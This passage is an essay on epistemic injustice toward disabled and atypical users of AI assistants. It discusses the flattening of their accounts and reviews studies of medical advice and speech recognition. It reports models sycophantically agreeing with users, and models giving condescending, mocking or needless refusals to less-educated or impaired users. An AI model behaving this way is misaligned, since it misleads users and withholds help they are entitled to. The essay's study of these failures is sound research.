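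The jump to 100 per cent is a risk with language models because of sycophancy, their tendency to agree with the user whatever the evidence. Sycophancy gives users a credibility excess, meaning more belief than the evidence warrants. This can hurt people whom others habitually doubt, even though they may welcome being believed. If Noreen had wrongly blamed her tablets and said she was stopping them, an assistant that simply agreed would have been dangerous. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey has argued that a credibility excess can itself amount to testimonial injustice.

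A sycophantic assistant also doesn't take the user seriously as a source of knowledge. It would have agreed just as readily if Noreen had said that the dizziness came afterwards, so her word doesn't affect what it treats as true about the world. It can also flatter and misread her at the same time. It might tell Noreen that she is right and then repeat the summary that blames the dose, because it misread her as making that claim.

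## The philosophical argument over flattened accounts and missing concepts

An assistant could restore Noreen's missing fact with one sentence of standard English. Other accounts depend on an idea that standard terms leave out. In a second invented case, Callum, who is autistic, has a new manager who dislikes the way he moves his hands in meetings. He types to an assistant, "stimming is how i listen. she wants quiet hands. cant do both. need email to her." The assistant drafts a courteous email in which Callum explains that his autism causes repetitive hand movements, that he finds them hard to suppress in meetings, and that he would be grateful for her understanding.

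The assistant's draft leaves out Callum's reason, though it contains no false statement and doesn't cast doubt on his honesty. He can keep his hands still or he can listen, but not both. The manager will learn only that he has a symptom he struggles to control, and she may kindly offer to help him control it. This is flattening, which means restating an account in standard terms and losing its distinctive content, order or concepts. Whether it is also a hermeneutical injustice depends partly on who has the missing concept. Perhaps nobody does, or perhaps autistic people have it and the people around them don't use it. The concept may also have appeared in the model's training data, with the model still defaulting to the majority's terms.

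### What "stimming" means

Stimming is repetitive movement such as flapping the hands, flicking the fingers or rocking. The standard American manual of psychiatric diagnoses calls much the same movements "stereotypy". As Dinishak explains in *Autistic autobiography and hermeneutical injustice* (2021), professionals have routinely treated these movements as a problem that may interfere with attention and learning, and have tried to reduce or replace them. One such practice, "quiet hands", teaches people not to flap. Autistic activists answered with the phrase "loud hands", and their vocabulary supports the opposite advice. They argue that stimming may help people cope, and they oppose attempts to stop any form of it that causes no injury.

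Dinishak builds on the philosopher Ian Hacking, who observed that non-autistic people inherited a rich language for feelings and intentions, which people like them had refined throughout history. Little of that language was made for autistic experience, and autistic writers are now creating their own, partly by adapting old words. For example, where some researchers describe autistic people's sensitivity to light as visual "acuity", autistic writers use the language of pain, though even that is an imperfect fit. Dinishak argues that ignoring such adaptations is a hermeneutical injustice, and that it can happen even when researchers include autistic people in their work.

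She gives words so much importance because, on her account, the two-way misunderstanding that Milton described affects even how people read each other's faces and gestures. The autistic writer Julia Bascom describes flapping that means "this menu feels nice" but that onlookers take for something close to an obscene gesture. When people cannot read each other's movements, they have to rely on what each says about them. A text assistant cannot see Callum's hands, so his word for what they do is the only evidence it has.

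Dinishak's examples come from autistic people who publish books, essays and videos, and their views differ. Melanie Yergeau, an autistic scholar, writes of sometimes not knowing what a hand movement means and asks why it must mean anything. An assistant that always explained stimming as communication would flatten Yergeau's account too.

### When nobody has the concept

Before anyone who stimmed had described what it was like, a man like Callum could have called his movements a bad habit or used the clinicians' term, but he might not have understood why meetings went badly when he sat still. Goetze (2018), in *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice*, calls this "effacement". The harm is cognitive because the person cannot make sense of his own experience. Goetze distinguishes it from communicative harm, in which the person understands the experience but cannot convey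 it to others.

Present-day examples are hard to give, since anyone who could state the missing concept would already have it. One that comes close is a user who writes that the office lights "hurt but not hurt, more like too much white". An assistant will probably restate this as sensitivity to bright light. It can't be at fault for lacking a word that doesn't exist. But Fricker describes a hearer's virtue of remembering that a speaker may be struggling because of a gap in the shared concepts, not because she is talking nonsense. An assistant could act on that by keeping the odd phrase or asking about it. Ramsoomair (2025), in *Pressing Matters*, doubts that models can do this unprompted, because they learn from existing text and have no experience of their own from which to notice what that text lacks.

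Preserving each user's phrases would still not create a concept. Goetze cites Wittgenstein's argument that someone who invents a private term can't be sure of applying it to the same thing each time, and that a term gets a settled meaning only when a community uses it. For example, a professor had harassed Carmita Wood at work, but she could not name what he had done until she talked to Lin Farley, who had been comparing similar experiences with her students at Cornell. Together they found a pattern and named it "sexual harassment."

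Milano and Prunkl (2025), in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, argue that personalised systems make such comparisons harder. They call the result epistemic fragmentation, in which people have little or no access to what others in a similar position see. A woman whose social media feed shows her only badly paid jobs can't tell whether men see the same advertisements. When a US health-care algorithm gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally ill white patients, scientists checking hospital data noticed, rather than the patients. Milano and Prunkl write about profiling in feeds, advertisements and risk scores, but the point extends to private chats. Callum sees only his own draft, so he can't tell whether the assistant has made an odd choice or rewrites every autistic employee's email the same way.

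This obstacle is real but limited. Milano and Prunkl themselves say that the internet has made it easier than ever for members of marginalised groups to find each other, and that isolation can give someone room to try out an idea before defending it in public. The danger is greatest for people who talk to an assistant instead of others like themselves.

### When a community has the concept and others do not use it

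Callum understands stimming but his manager doesn't, and Fricker's theory can seem not to cover his case. The philosophers José Medina, Rebecca Mason and Kristie Dotson read her as saying that hermeneutical injustice requires a gap in everyone's understanding, which would overlook the many groups that have developed their own concepts. Fricker replied that by shared concepts she means only those that almost anyone can use and expect almost anyone else to understand. A smaller community can therefore use a concept daily without it being shared in this sense.

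Goetze accepts this reply and calls the smaller community's work "hermeneutical dissent". On Goetze's account, the basic harm is that an important experience is unintelligible at a crucial moment, either to the person who has it or to the person she is trying to tell. Callum's email to his manager is such a moment. Goetze distinguishes six versions of the injustice by who has the concept. If only autistic people understood stimming, Callum could explain himself only to them. But some researchers and other outsiders now use the word, so his case is closer to what Goetze calls "obstruction", where a concept has spread but has not reached everyone who matters.

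Some hearers lack the concept because nobody has told them about it, while others have had the chance to learn it and refuse. Gaile Pohlhaus calls this refusal wilful hermeneutical ignorance, and Dotson calls the resulting wrong contributory injustice, because it keeps people from contributing what they know. A manager who has never met the word "stimming" is uninformed, but a therapist who has heard autistic adults explain it many times and still records all hand-flapping as a deficit to remove fits Pohlhaus's description much better.

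*Automating autism* (Keyes, 2020) examines what researchers, companies and journalists wrote about software to diagnose autism and about Daivergent, a company that employs autistic people to label data for machine learning. Keyes concludes that the writing about both portrays autistic people as asocial and unable to know and understand, and therefore as less than full agents. Some of the diagnostic researchers hope to replace conversations between doctors, patients and families with measurements they consider more objective. This would leave less room for what autistic people say about themselves.

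Keyes also sees a flaw in the usual remedies, such as transparency and accountability, which depend on people being able to complain to the developers of a system that harms them. If the developers already think that autistic people don't understand their own lives, the complaints will achieve little. AI ethics had also rarely addressed disability. Keyes cites a 2019 review of 1,659 abstracts in the field, only eleven of which contained a keyword related to disability.

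The study closely reads texts from two areas of AI, so it can't show what the developers of today's assistants believe. Not every diagnostic tool denies people's standing to speak, since a small child may have no account to give and a camera might help a doctor notice something sooner. Keyes's argument is strongest where a measurement overrides what an autistic person can and does say.

### When the model knows the word and does not use it

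Today's assistants can define "stimming" and explain why autistic people object to "quiet hands". The assistant that wrote Callum's email could have done both in its next message, but it had no tendency to use the concept without being asked to define it.

*A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI* (Mollema, 2025) describes the same gap between defining a concept and using it. The Akan people of West Africa explain much of human life with concepts such as *okra*, which gives life to the body, and *sunsum*, an activating principle in the person. In July 2025, Mollema asked ChatGPT four questions, including what gives life to the body and what drives a person. The answers drew on the usual Western sources and mentioned no Akan concepts, although the model could have defined them.

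The test had only four questions, and nothing in them suggested that the user wanted an Akan answer. Mollema agrees that models should not give one by default. Callum has a stronger complaint, because he supplied the concept himself and the assistant removed it from his message. That is a worse fault than failing to volunteer a minority's idea.

Miragoli (2024), in *Conformism, Ignorance & Injustice*, calls the underlying habit "epistemic conformism", which means treating information as relevant only if, and only because, it is statistically dominant. People writing emails about an employee's condition usually name a symptom and ask for patience, so a system that follows common patterns will tend to produce that kind of email even when the employee has said something else. In Milano and Prunkl's terms, this is a failure to apply a concept, rather than to form or adopt it. Their examples concern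 people who don't apply a concept to themselves, whereas here the hearer fails to apply it to the speaker.

Pohlhaus's wilful ignorance is an awkward fit because it requires a refusal and, according to the objection from agency, a model can't refuse anything. Kay and colleagues attribute the wilfulness to the people who make and oversee the technology, whose position of power may keep them from correcting a misrepresentation even after others have shown them evidence of it. By that standard, a developer that received a hundred complaints like Callum's and left the model unchanged would be wilfully ignorant. One that had never heard of the problem would not be, though it might be negligent if it had never asked autistic users.

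### What the theories about AI add

Several philosophers have coined terms for what AI does to people's concepts. The terms overlap a good deal, because most describe a system that learns common patterns and then misdescribes people who don't fit them. The main difference is where they place the harm.

Kay and colleagues define generative hermeneutical ignorance as a model's misrepresentation or erasure, in its output, of people whose lives it lacks the means to interpret. Their example is a set of 2023 images from the image generator Midjourney, in which Native Americans and Japanese feudal warriors pose for group selfies with broad American smiles. They attribute this to the model's lack of a body and a cultural history. That explanation doesn't fit Callum's email very well, because the relevant knowledge was in the training text and the model could have reproduced it.

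The same authors use "access injustice" for cases in which people get worse information because of who they are. GPT-3.5, for instance, gave different death tolls for the same airstrikes depending on the language of the question. Access injustice affects what a person learns from the system, while flattening affects what other people learn from that person. An assistant could do both to Callum by answering his questions less fully because he writes in fragments and then weakening what he says to his manager.

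Mollema is more concerned with what happens over years. He describes a process he calls generative hermeneutical erasure, in which people who rely on AI systems gradually adopt the majority's terms until their own fall out of use. Callum might stop typing "stimming" once he notices that it never appears in the draft, and his colleagues would then have one less chance to learn the word. Mollema developed the idea for cultures that colonial powers had dominated, so applying it to disability is an analogy. The idea is also a forecast, and his evidence for it is mixed. One of his examples is the Chinese model DeepSeek's refusal to identify the dissident artist Ai Weiwei, which looks like a deliberate block rather than a case of common ideas crowding out rare ones.

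In *Automated opioid risk scores*, Pozzi (2023) returns to NarxCare, the system that gave Kathryn a high risk score, and asks who controls the meaning of "addiction". Medicine has a workable definition of addiction, so no concept is missing. But NarxCare bases its scores on indirect signs, such as how far patients travel for a prescription and how many doctors they see. Those signs also fit people who live in the countryside or have complicated illnesses. In practice, being at risk of addiction comes to mean matching the signs. Kathryn worked out that strong medicines for her sick pets had probably raised her score, but she still couldn't clear her record. Pozzi uses the term "automated hermeneutical appropriation" for the way the system fixes a meaning without human oversight, which makes it harder for doctors and patients to understand and discuss what is happening. In interviews she cites,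 one clinician admitted to keeping the report secret from patients as far as possible.

Callum's position is much better than Kathryn's, because he can read the draft and change it. Pozzi's account would fit if Callum's employer used an assistant to turn staff requests into form entries that he never saw. She makes a similar point about standardised medical protocols, which can exclude whatever patients can't express in the required format. A doctor who takes the time to hear the rest can make up for a rigid protocol, so a standard format does most harm when nobody asks about what it leaves out.

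Ramsoomair explains why a fluent restatement can be worse than a clumsy one. She borrows Medina's term "epistemic friction" for the productive tension between differing points of view. If the manager had read "stimming is how I listen", she might have been puzzled and asked what it meant, and concepts spread through such conversations. The polished email gives her nothing to ask about. Ramsoomair adds that people who don't understand something often say so, while a model tends to produce a plausible answer and, if that fails, another one.

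This is too strong as a general description, because assistants now sometimes ask what a user means. Ramsoomair herself allows that the flat voice may reflect immature technology. She describes Michael Bommer, a man with terminal cancer who recorded 300 sentences and 150 stories so that an AI version of him could talk to his family in his own manner. Still, copying a man's style from material he has prepared is easier than noticing that a stranger's unfamiliar word expresses an idea. Friction also burdens some people more than others. Callum may have explained stimming to every manager he has had, and he might reasonably prefer an email that does it for him. The assistant could have spared him the trouble by explaining his reason clearly.

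### Summaries, standard wording and borrowed concepts

Every summary leaves something out, so a loss of detail proves little by itself. But the assistant didn't need to cut Callum's reason to save space, because "Stimming helps me listen, so please don't ask me to stop" is shorter than its draft and keeps the reason. A more useful test is whether a reader would draw the same practical conclusions from both versions. The manager could work out from Callum's own words, but not from the draft, that she would lose his attention if he kept his hands still.

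Putting an account into a standard form can even recover meaning that readers would otherwise miss. If the assistant had listed Noreen's events in date order, the dizziness would have come before the higher dose and her point would have been clear. Her case may be hermeneutical after all on Medina's broader definition, which Milano and Prunkl adopt. That definition covers people whose expressive style makes them unintelligible to hearers, even when every word is familiar. Still, careful reordering would have helped Noreen more than leaving her messages exactly as she typed them.

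Many users also ask for standard wording, often for good reasons. Callum's personnel department may act faster on a clinical phrase than on "loud hands". An assistant that supplies the phrase at his request is acting as a translator, and if anyone treats him unjustly, it is the employer who responds only to clinical language. But an assistant can use standard wording without adopting the standard concept. For example, "repetitive movements that help me concentrate" would suit a personnel form and preserve Callum's meaning.

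The critics' argument is harder to make when a model gives people concepts they lacked. Goetze calls it "separation" when someone can't make sense of her own experience but another group already has the concept she needs. In Fricker's example, Wendy Sanford, an upper-class Republican in the United States, blamed herself for her post-partum depression until a friend took her to a feminist meeting where other women already understood the condition. A woman who has flapped her hands in private since childhood, and is ashamed of it, could describe the habit to an assistant and learn that other people call it stimming and value it. Goetze thinks a fair hearer would do much the same by directing her to the group that has the concept.

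Assistants might also help people who know a concept but have never applied it to themselves. Milano and Prunkl describe Aimee, a character in the television series *Sex Education*, who recognises that she was sexually assaulted on a bus only after friends ask her about it. Kay and colleagues expect AI to help isolated people interpret their experiences, but they don't consider it a substitute for the gatherings where marginalised groups develop their ideas.

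These benefits count against Mollema's forecast. The system that removes "stimming" from Callum's email may introduce the word to thousands of people who would never have met an autistic activist, and none of these philosophers has measured which effect is larger. The benefit depends largely on which version of the concept people receive. If the woman who flaps in private learned only that she had "stereotypies" and how to stop them, she would have a name for her habit but also another reason to be ashamed of it.

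### When a loss becomes an injustice

Symons and Alvarado (2022), in *Epistemic injustice and data science technologies*, accept that such technologies can harm people as knowers without treating them unjustly. When someone can't make an important experience understood, Fricker calls this a hermeneutical injustice only if it results from the marginalisation of a group they belong to. Clanchy (2023), in *Whose Hermeneutical Marginalization?*, objects that this rule can't properly account for one of Fricker's own main examples, Joe Rose in Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*. A religious zealot stalks Rose, who can't get his partner or the police to see the danger. The dispute matters less for autistic people, since professionals formed much of the official vocabulary of autism without them, than for people whose style is simply eccentric, who may suffer the same loss without belonging to any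 marginalised group.

These arguments suggest that a lost detail becomes a hermeneutical injustice if it matters to the person at that moment, if it disappears because the standard terms were developed without people like him, and if he neither chose the standard version nor had a fair chance to correct it. Where a better concept exists, the case is stronger if the assistant could have used it, as it could once Callum had typed the word. Where no concept exists yet, nobody can expect the assistant to supply the right term, but it is fair to expect it to keep the person's own phrase or ask about it.

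Callum's reason clearly matters to him, and he did not ask for clinical language. It is less certain why the assistant flattened his explanation, since it might do the same to anybody's unusual explanation. A useful comparison would be the email it writes for a colleague who says that doodling is how she listens. If the assistant keeps her reason but drops his, the fault probably lies in how the model treats autistic people's concepts, not in a general tendency to write bland emails.

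Callum can correct the draft, but only if he notices the change and trusts his own wording over the assistant's more professional tone. If he sends the email as it stands, his manager may put it in his staff file, and the next manager will read, apparently in Callum's own words, that he has been trying to keep his hands still.

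## Experiments that keep the content and change how it is said

A paired-prompt test gives a model two inputs that differ in only one respect and compares the answers. Comparing Callum's email with his doodling colleague's would be one such test. Researchers have run many on medical questions, keeping the facts the same and changing the typing, tone or length. If the answers differ more than chance would explain, the model is sensitive to form. The difference doesn't show why, since the model may have learned to treat hesitant writers as less credible, or it may just process odd spacing poorly. It also doesn't prove harm in use, because a real user can object to a bad answer, ask again or ignore it.

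The written tests mostly use text that a program altered or invented. The speech tests use recordings of disabled people, so they are much better evidence about atypical communicators.

### Typos, extra spaces and hesitant wording

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) made nine altered versions of each of 225 patient cases, some about cancer and some from a Reddit forum for health questions. Simple rules added typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or changed the capitalisation. A small language model, Llama-3-8B, changed or removed the patient's gender and rewrote messages in hesitant or colourful language. Four models (GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and a medical model called Palmyra-Med) then advised on whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed a test or other resource.

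Every alteration affected the advice about managing at home. The average shift was 6.4 per cent for extra spaces, 7.0 for typos, 9.8 for hesitant wording and 12.9 for colourful wording. Advice about coming in shifted less, by between 0.9 and 5.4 per cent for the same four changes. The models also tended to recommend less care when the wording was altered. For visits, such reductions rose by about 4 percentage points with extra spaces and 2.4 with hesitant wording, though neither typos nor hesitant wording led the models to offer fewer tests. Some of the reductions were errors when judged against clinicians' answers. Accuracy also fell when the researchers ran altered cases through simulated conversations between AI agents, so a chance to ask questions did not remove the problem.

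The result for extra spaces is the most useful one for the dispute about prejudice. Few people think badly of someone for typing extra spaces, but the spaces change how the software splits a message into tokens, and a model may be worse at processing sequences that were rare in its training data. Part of the effect is therefore probably brittleness rather than a stereotype. Brittleness can still affect groups unequally, since the models made about 7 per cent more errors for female patients than for male ones after the researchers added spaces.

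Hesitant wording is harder to interpret because a hedge can express real doubt. Someone who writes "I think I was maybe dizzy" may be unsure, and a hearer who gives that report less weight than "I was dizzy" could be right to do so. In the experiment, however, Llama added the hedges to messages whose writers had expressed no such doubt. Some people ordinarily speak in a way that resembles those rewritten messages. A person with aphasia may say "kind of" while searching for a noun, and an anxious person may hedge even facts she knows well, such as her date of birth. A model that always treats hedges as doubt will give both people's reports too little weight.

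Confident wording carries the opposite risk. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) reports that GPT-4o became less accurate when a query included someone's opinion in assertive language, and it advises users to hedge. This advice is hard to reconcile with the finding that hedging shifts the recommended care. An autistic user who prefers to speak bluntly would also find the advice hard to follow, and the assistant might then give too much weight to that user's wrong guess about a diagnosis.

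### Comparing models with medical students

Gourabathina and colleagues had no human readers in that study, so it can't show whether a doctor would have done better. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) added human readers in *The MedPerturb Dataset*. They prepared 800 texts from 200 cases, including hesitant versions in which Llama-3-8B had inserted words such as "possibly" and "sort of". They put the same three questions to four models (again GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a version of Palmyra-Med) and to 36 American medical students, with three students reading each text. They conclude that changes of gender and style affect models more than people.

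The conclusion may be right, but it rests on mutual information, which is a poor measure of consistency. Mutual information measures how well the answers to the original texts predict the answers to the altered ones. If a model says "no" to home care for all 100 patients in both versions, it is perfectly consistent, yet its mutual information is zero because its answers never vary. A student who says "yes" for half the patients, then reverses a tenth of the "yes" answers and a tenth of the "no" answers on the altered texts, is less consistent but scores higher, at about 0.53 bits out of a possible 1.

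This could easily have happened in the study, since the models recommended home care for almost nobody and tests for almost everybody. Their low scores may partly reflect that uniform caution. A fairer comparison would count how often each answer changed, which anyone could do because the data are public.

The researchers did count changed answers in another part of the study, where the students' answers changed more than the models'. GPT-4 played both doctor and patient in a conversation based on each case, then rewrote the patient's replies as a third-person summary. Given these summaries instead of the original case descriptions, the students recommended home care over 30 per cent more often and tests about 20 per cent less often. The models' average advice barely changed. No student saw two versions of the same case, so some of the changed answers reflect disagreement between students,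 but random disagreement would not shift the average so far in one direction.

The MedPerturb study suggests as one explanation that the machine-written texts left out or played down symptoms. If so, Noreen's doctor could underestimate her dizziness after reading an assistant's summary, even without distrusting her. The students were early in their training, and experienced doctors might notice more gaps.

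### Rambling accounts

Adding typos and hedges doesn't change the order of a story. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (Mama, Sheri and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing a case like Noreen's kettle. The researchers had a language model write 3,600 sets of three patient descriptions, each set based on one list of symptoms. In each set, one description is short and clear, one has some digressions, and the longest, at 150 to 390 words, digresses a lot. In an example about psoriasis, the patient breaks off to talk about a cat called Whiskers and twice loses track of what she was saying.

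The experiment tested whether three models could identify the disease described. BERT's accuracy fell from 98.3 per cent on clear descriptions to 79.2 per cent on the most rambling ones, ClinicalBERT's from 97.9 to 86.2 per cent, and Flan-T5's from 97.1 to 87.1 per cent. The experiment did not test human readers.

These figures are weak evidence about current assistants because all three models are small and of an older kind. Mama and colleagues also trained them to pick a diagnosis using only clear descriptions, so worse performance on unfamiliar text was to be expected. The medical facts also changed between versions. The clear psoriasis description mentions irritated skin and dented nails, whereas the longest one adds hives, terrible itching and a remark about pollen, all of which could suggest an allergy. A model that changes its answer may therefore be responding to the hives rather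 than to the mention of the cat.

The invented patients are also a language model's caricatures of confused elderly people. They say "oh dear" and "goodness gracious" and forget what they were talking about. Noreen's messages are terse and she doesn't lose her thread, but she puts the decisive fact last.

### Hopeful and doubtful questions

*This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, respond to the way patients frame their questions. Each model read summaries of clinical trials and answered questions about the treatment that were phrased in a hopeful or a doubtful way, such as "Does X work for Y?" or "Does X not work for Y?" The study used 6,614 pairs of questions. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether the two answers in a pair drew the same conclusion from the trials.

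The answers agreed 72.0 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked the hopeful question twice, word for word, the answers still agreed only 76.2 per cent of the time. So framing accounts for about 4 percentage points, and most of the disagreement would have occurred anyway. A researcher who sent Noreen's account and a neat version of it to a model once each, and got different advice, might have found only this ordinary variation.

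The effect grew when the simulated patient pressed the same view over four turns, with agreement at 70.7 per cent for opposed framings and 78.4 per cent for repeated ones. Sycophancy may explain some of the effect. Some of the questions also differed in more than framing, since "My doctor says X won't work for Y" contains a reason for doubt that its counterpart lacks.

Yun and colleagues found that plain language did not make models easier to sway, though they had expected it to. With 726 questions in everyday terms, such as "womb cancer" for "uterine carcinosarcoma", agreement was 75.5 per cent for repeated questions and 71.9 per cent for opposed ones, almost the same as for technical wording. This is mildly encouraging for people who don't know the medical words. But the models had already received the right documents, every question was a complete sentence from a template, and the study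 had no human comparison.

An earlier paper, *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024), found larger differences, but it varied both who was asking and how they wrote. It tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B on 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. It put a short biography of the user before each question and left the question itself unchanged. The biography could describe someone with little schooling or limited English, and could imitate that person's way of writing. On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were less accurate for these users than when they had no biography.

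Claude also declined to answer almost 11 per cent of the questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 per cent of questions with no biography. The researchers judged about 44 per cent of its refusals to less educated users condescending or mocking, and some imitated broken English. Companies have long since replaced these models, so the figures describe only past models. They also don't separate the effect of the stated background from the effect of the writing style. Experiments that state a disability have the same problem unless they keep the style constant.

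### What the written tests leave out

None of these experiments uses messages collected specifically from disabled people. Some of the Reddit posts probably came from disabled writers, but nobody recorded which. *The Medium is the Message* uses its alterations to represent patients with health anxiety, a dramatic disposition, limited English or little skill with technology. It does not list disability, although some of the alterations resemble the effects a motor or language impairment can have on typing.

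A program can also get important features of disabled people's writing wrong. It adds typos at random, but a writer with dyslexia may misspell a word the same way every time, which a model could learn to read from context. Someone with aphasia may leave out the verb, while the program only adds "maybe" to a finished sentence. None of the experiments covers telegraphic messages like "Walk dog" or the clipped text of an AAC user who writes 2 words a minute. None changes only the order of the facts, which is the change needed to test Noreen's case.

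One practical reason for the gap is that comparing a fragment with a clear version requires someone to write the clear version, and to do that they have to decide what the fragment means. If a researcher had rewritten "was before though" as a remark about older dizzy spells, the experiment would have repeated Noreen's mistake. Only the person who wrote the message can reliably say what it meant, and she may find it hard to explain.

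### Scoring a transcript by hand

Speech researchers can often avoid that problem by having people read sentences aloud, so the intended words are known in advance. In one example from *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2026), a speaker with severe dysarthria said, "The misguided souls have lost their way." GPT-4o, which accepts audio directly, produced "The soldiers have lost."

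To find the word error rate, one lines up the two sentences so that as few words as possible differ:

| Spoken | The | misguided | souls | have | lost | their | way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribed | The | – | soldiers | have | lost | – | – |
| Error | none | dropped | changed | none | none | dropped | dropped |

One word has changed, three are missing and none has been added. The speaker said seven words, so the rate is

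(1 + 3 + 0) ÷ 7 ≈ 0.571, or 57.1 per cent.

The transcript is also a grammatical English sentence, which makes the error worse because it is harder to notice than a garbled line. An assistant that received "The soldiers have lost" as text might sensibly ask which battle the speaker meant. The speaker would then have to explain that there were no soldiers, using the same recogniser that made the error. The result is Peet's misplaced responsibility, though a preference for common sequences of words is not obviously the prejudicial stereotype that his account requires.

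Word error rate treats every word as equally important. If Noreen said, "I was dizzy before he put it up," and a recogniser changed "before" to "when", it would make one error in eight words, a rate of 12.5 per cent. The sentence would then support the explanation she was trying to rule out. Dropping "the" from a sentence of the same length would give the same rate but harm nobody. Scores that compare meanings can go wrong too. In one example below, a transcript that changed "bully" to "bullet" still scored 0.84 out of 1 on a popular measure of this kind.

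### Dysarthric speech

Alsayegh and Masood tested eight commercial services in September 2025 on 732 recordings. The speakers were eight people with dysarthria, five of whom had cerebral palsy and three amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. Their average word error rates, in per cent, were as follows:

| Service | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
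| AssemblyAI | 1.7 | 18.2 | 51.8 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 1.6 | 17.7 | 52.9 |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 2.8 | 21.8 | 64.0 |
| Deepgram Nova-3 Medical | 3.1 | 23.8 | 63.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 17.9 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.4 | 25.5 | 66.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.3 | 22.5 | 65.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.6 | 31.6 | 68.8 |

For mild dysarthria, most of these services do about as well as they do with typical speakers, for whom Alsayegh and Masood cite error rates below 5 per cent. For severe dysarthria, every service gets more than half the words wrong. GPT-4o and the Gemini models did no better than conventional recognisers, although their language models can predict what people are likely to say, which might have helped with unclear words.

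Results varied widely around these averages. Across all the services, 9.9 per cent of the severe recordings were transcribed perfectly and 27.8 per cent had an error rate of 100 per cent or more, and a speaker can't easily tell in advance which result to expect. Error rates also differed greatly between people in the same severity group. One severely dysarthric speaker averaged 49.3 per cent and another 77.5 per cent.

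The services also failed in different ways. When one speaker said, "Usually minus several buttons," GPT-4o wrote something that looks like Welsh. Gemini 2.5 Flash once produced about 4,019 words for an eight-word sentence. These errors are at least easy to spot, unlike the one involving soldiers.

However, the study had only four speakers in the severe group and two in each of the others. They read prepared sentences into a head-mounted microphone, so results could be worse with background noise. The study took its figure for typical speech from a different set of recordings, leaving out the typical speakers in the same collection. Results worsen too steeply with severity for this difference in recordings to account for the pattern, but the exact gap from typical speech is uncertain.

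Alsayegh and Masood then kept the recordings the same and changed the instructions. Asking for a word-for-word English transcript lowered GPT-4o's error rate for severe dysarthria from 60.1 per cent to between 52.9 and 54.5, depending on the exact wording. GPT-4o Mini's error rate fell from 66.0 to about 55 per cent. Much of the gain seems to have come from keeping the output in English, since without instructions the models had switched to other languages in 38 and 54 of the 284 severe recordings. An extra sentence telling them not to guess at unclear words made no consistent difference. But the fullest instruction raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate for moderate dysarthria from 22.5 to 27.1 per cent.

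### Telling the model about the speaker

A human listener who learns that someone has Parkinson's disease may adjust to quiet or breathy speech. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Moure, Pokel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten audio models make a similar adjustment, using 11,218 recordings from 437 people with Parkinson's, ALS, cerebral palsy or Down syndrome. The models received each recording either alone or with the speaker's diagnosis and increasingly detailed notes, which were based on a clinician's ratings of features such as slow speech or a breathy voice.

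The notes did not help. Four of the ten models hardly changed and five got worse, one by 20 percentage points. The tenth appeared to improve, but only because it had been describing the audio instead of transcribing it until it received proper instructions. The researchers also gave two models another speaker's notes or unrelated text of the same length. The wrong notes were no better than the right ones, and the unrelated text did almost as much damage, which suggests that the models were reacting to extra text in general rather than to information about the speaker.

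In some of the new errors, models got stuck in loops that echoed repetitions described in the notes, as if the description had led them to transcribe a disfluency. Another model, Gemma-4-12B, sometimes treated the recorded words as instructions and replied "I cannot fulfill this request" instead of transcribing them. Its refusal rate rose from 2.4 per cent to roughly 24 per cent with the clinical notes, and to 52 per cent for the short commands that people give to digital assistants.

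Training helped far more than notes did. Moure and colleagues trained one of the models, Voxtral-Small, on dysarthric recordings and tested it on speakers who were not in the training data. Without notes, its error rate fell from 13.9 to 6.7 per cent. Adding notes brought it to 6.6 per cent, a negligible difference. Even after training, correct and incorrect notes worked equally well. These results fit the earlier argument from averaging and show that at least part of the problem is fixable. The evidence is thinnest for the people who need the fix most, because only 21 of the recordings came from speakers with severe impairment. Two-thirds of the recordings came from people with Parkinson's.

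Moure and colleagues warn that a model may make unclear speech more fluent by changing its meaning, a risk they consider especially serious for people who use AAC. Their results also cast doubt on whether an assistant will understand a person's speech better just because she tells it her diagnosis, though telling it may affect the reply in other ways.

### Stuttered speech and its repair

It is unclear what a correct transcript of stuttered speech should contain, a problem that mostly doesn't arise with dysarthria. If someone says, "I I want to, um, go," the transcript could keep the repetition or give only the intended sentence. Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, scored 11 freely available models both ways on 3,430 samples from interviews with people who stutter. NVIDIA's Canary-1B-v2 had the lowest error rate against the intended words, at 13.9 per cent, followed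 by Whisper large-v3 at 16.1. When the models were scored against every sound the speakers made, Canary's error rate rose to 22.0 per cent, and a different NVIDIA model did best with 17.2.

The difference comes partly from how the models work. Canary and Whisper choose each word based on the words they have already written, so they tend to leave out repetitions. The other NVIDIA model relies more on the sound at each moment and keeps more of what was said. Toyin and colleagues argue that developers who score only one kind of transcript are implicitly deciding how a person's speech should appear. Someone dictating an article will usually want the repetitions removed, while a speech therapist will want them kept. Removing a stutter from a shopping list is hardly an injustice, but a speaker may reasonably object if it is removed from a published interview without their permission.

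Smoothing goes wrong when a model mistakes part of a stutter for a word. Whisper transcribed "you're you're you're a bully" as "your your bullet", and Canary transcribed it as "you're bullied", which turns the accused into the victim. Canary also changed "for uh as long as I was in the workforce" to "for long-standing the workforce". Prolonged sounds caused the fewest errors, and repeated fragments or phrases the most. These errors don't depend on any view about people who stutter, but they can leave the speaker having to disown a strange or offensive sentence.

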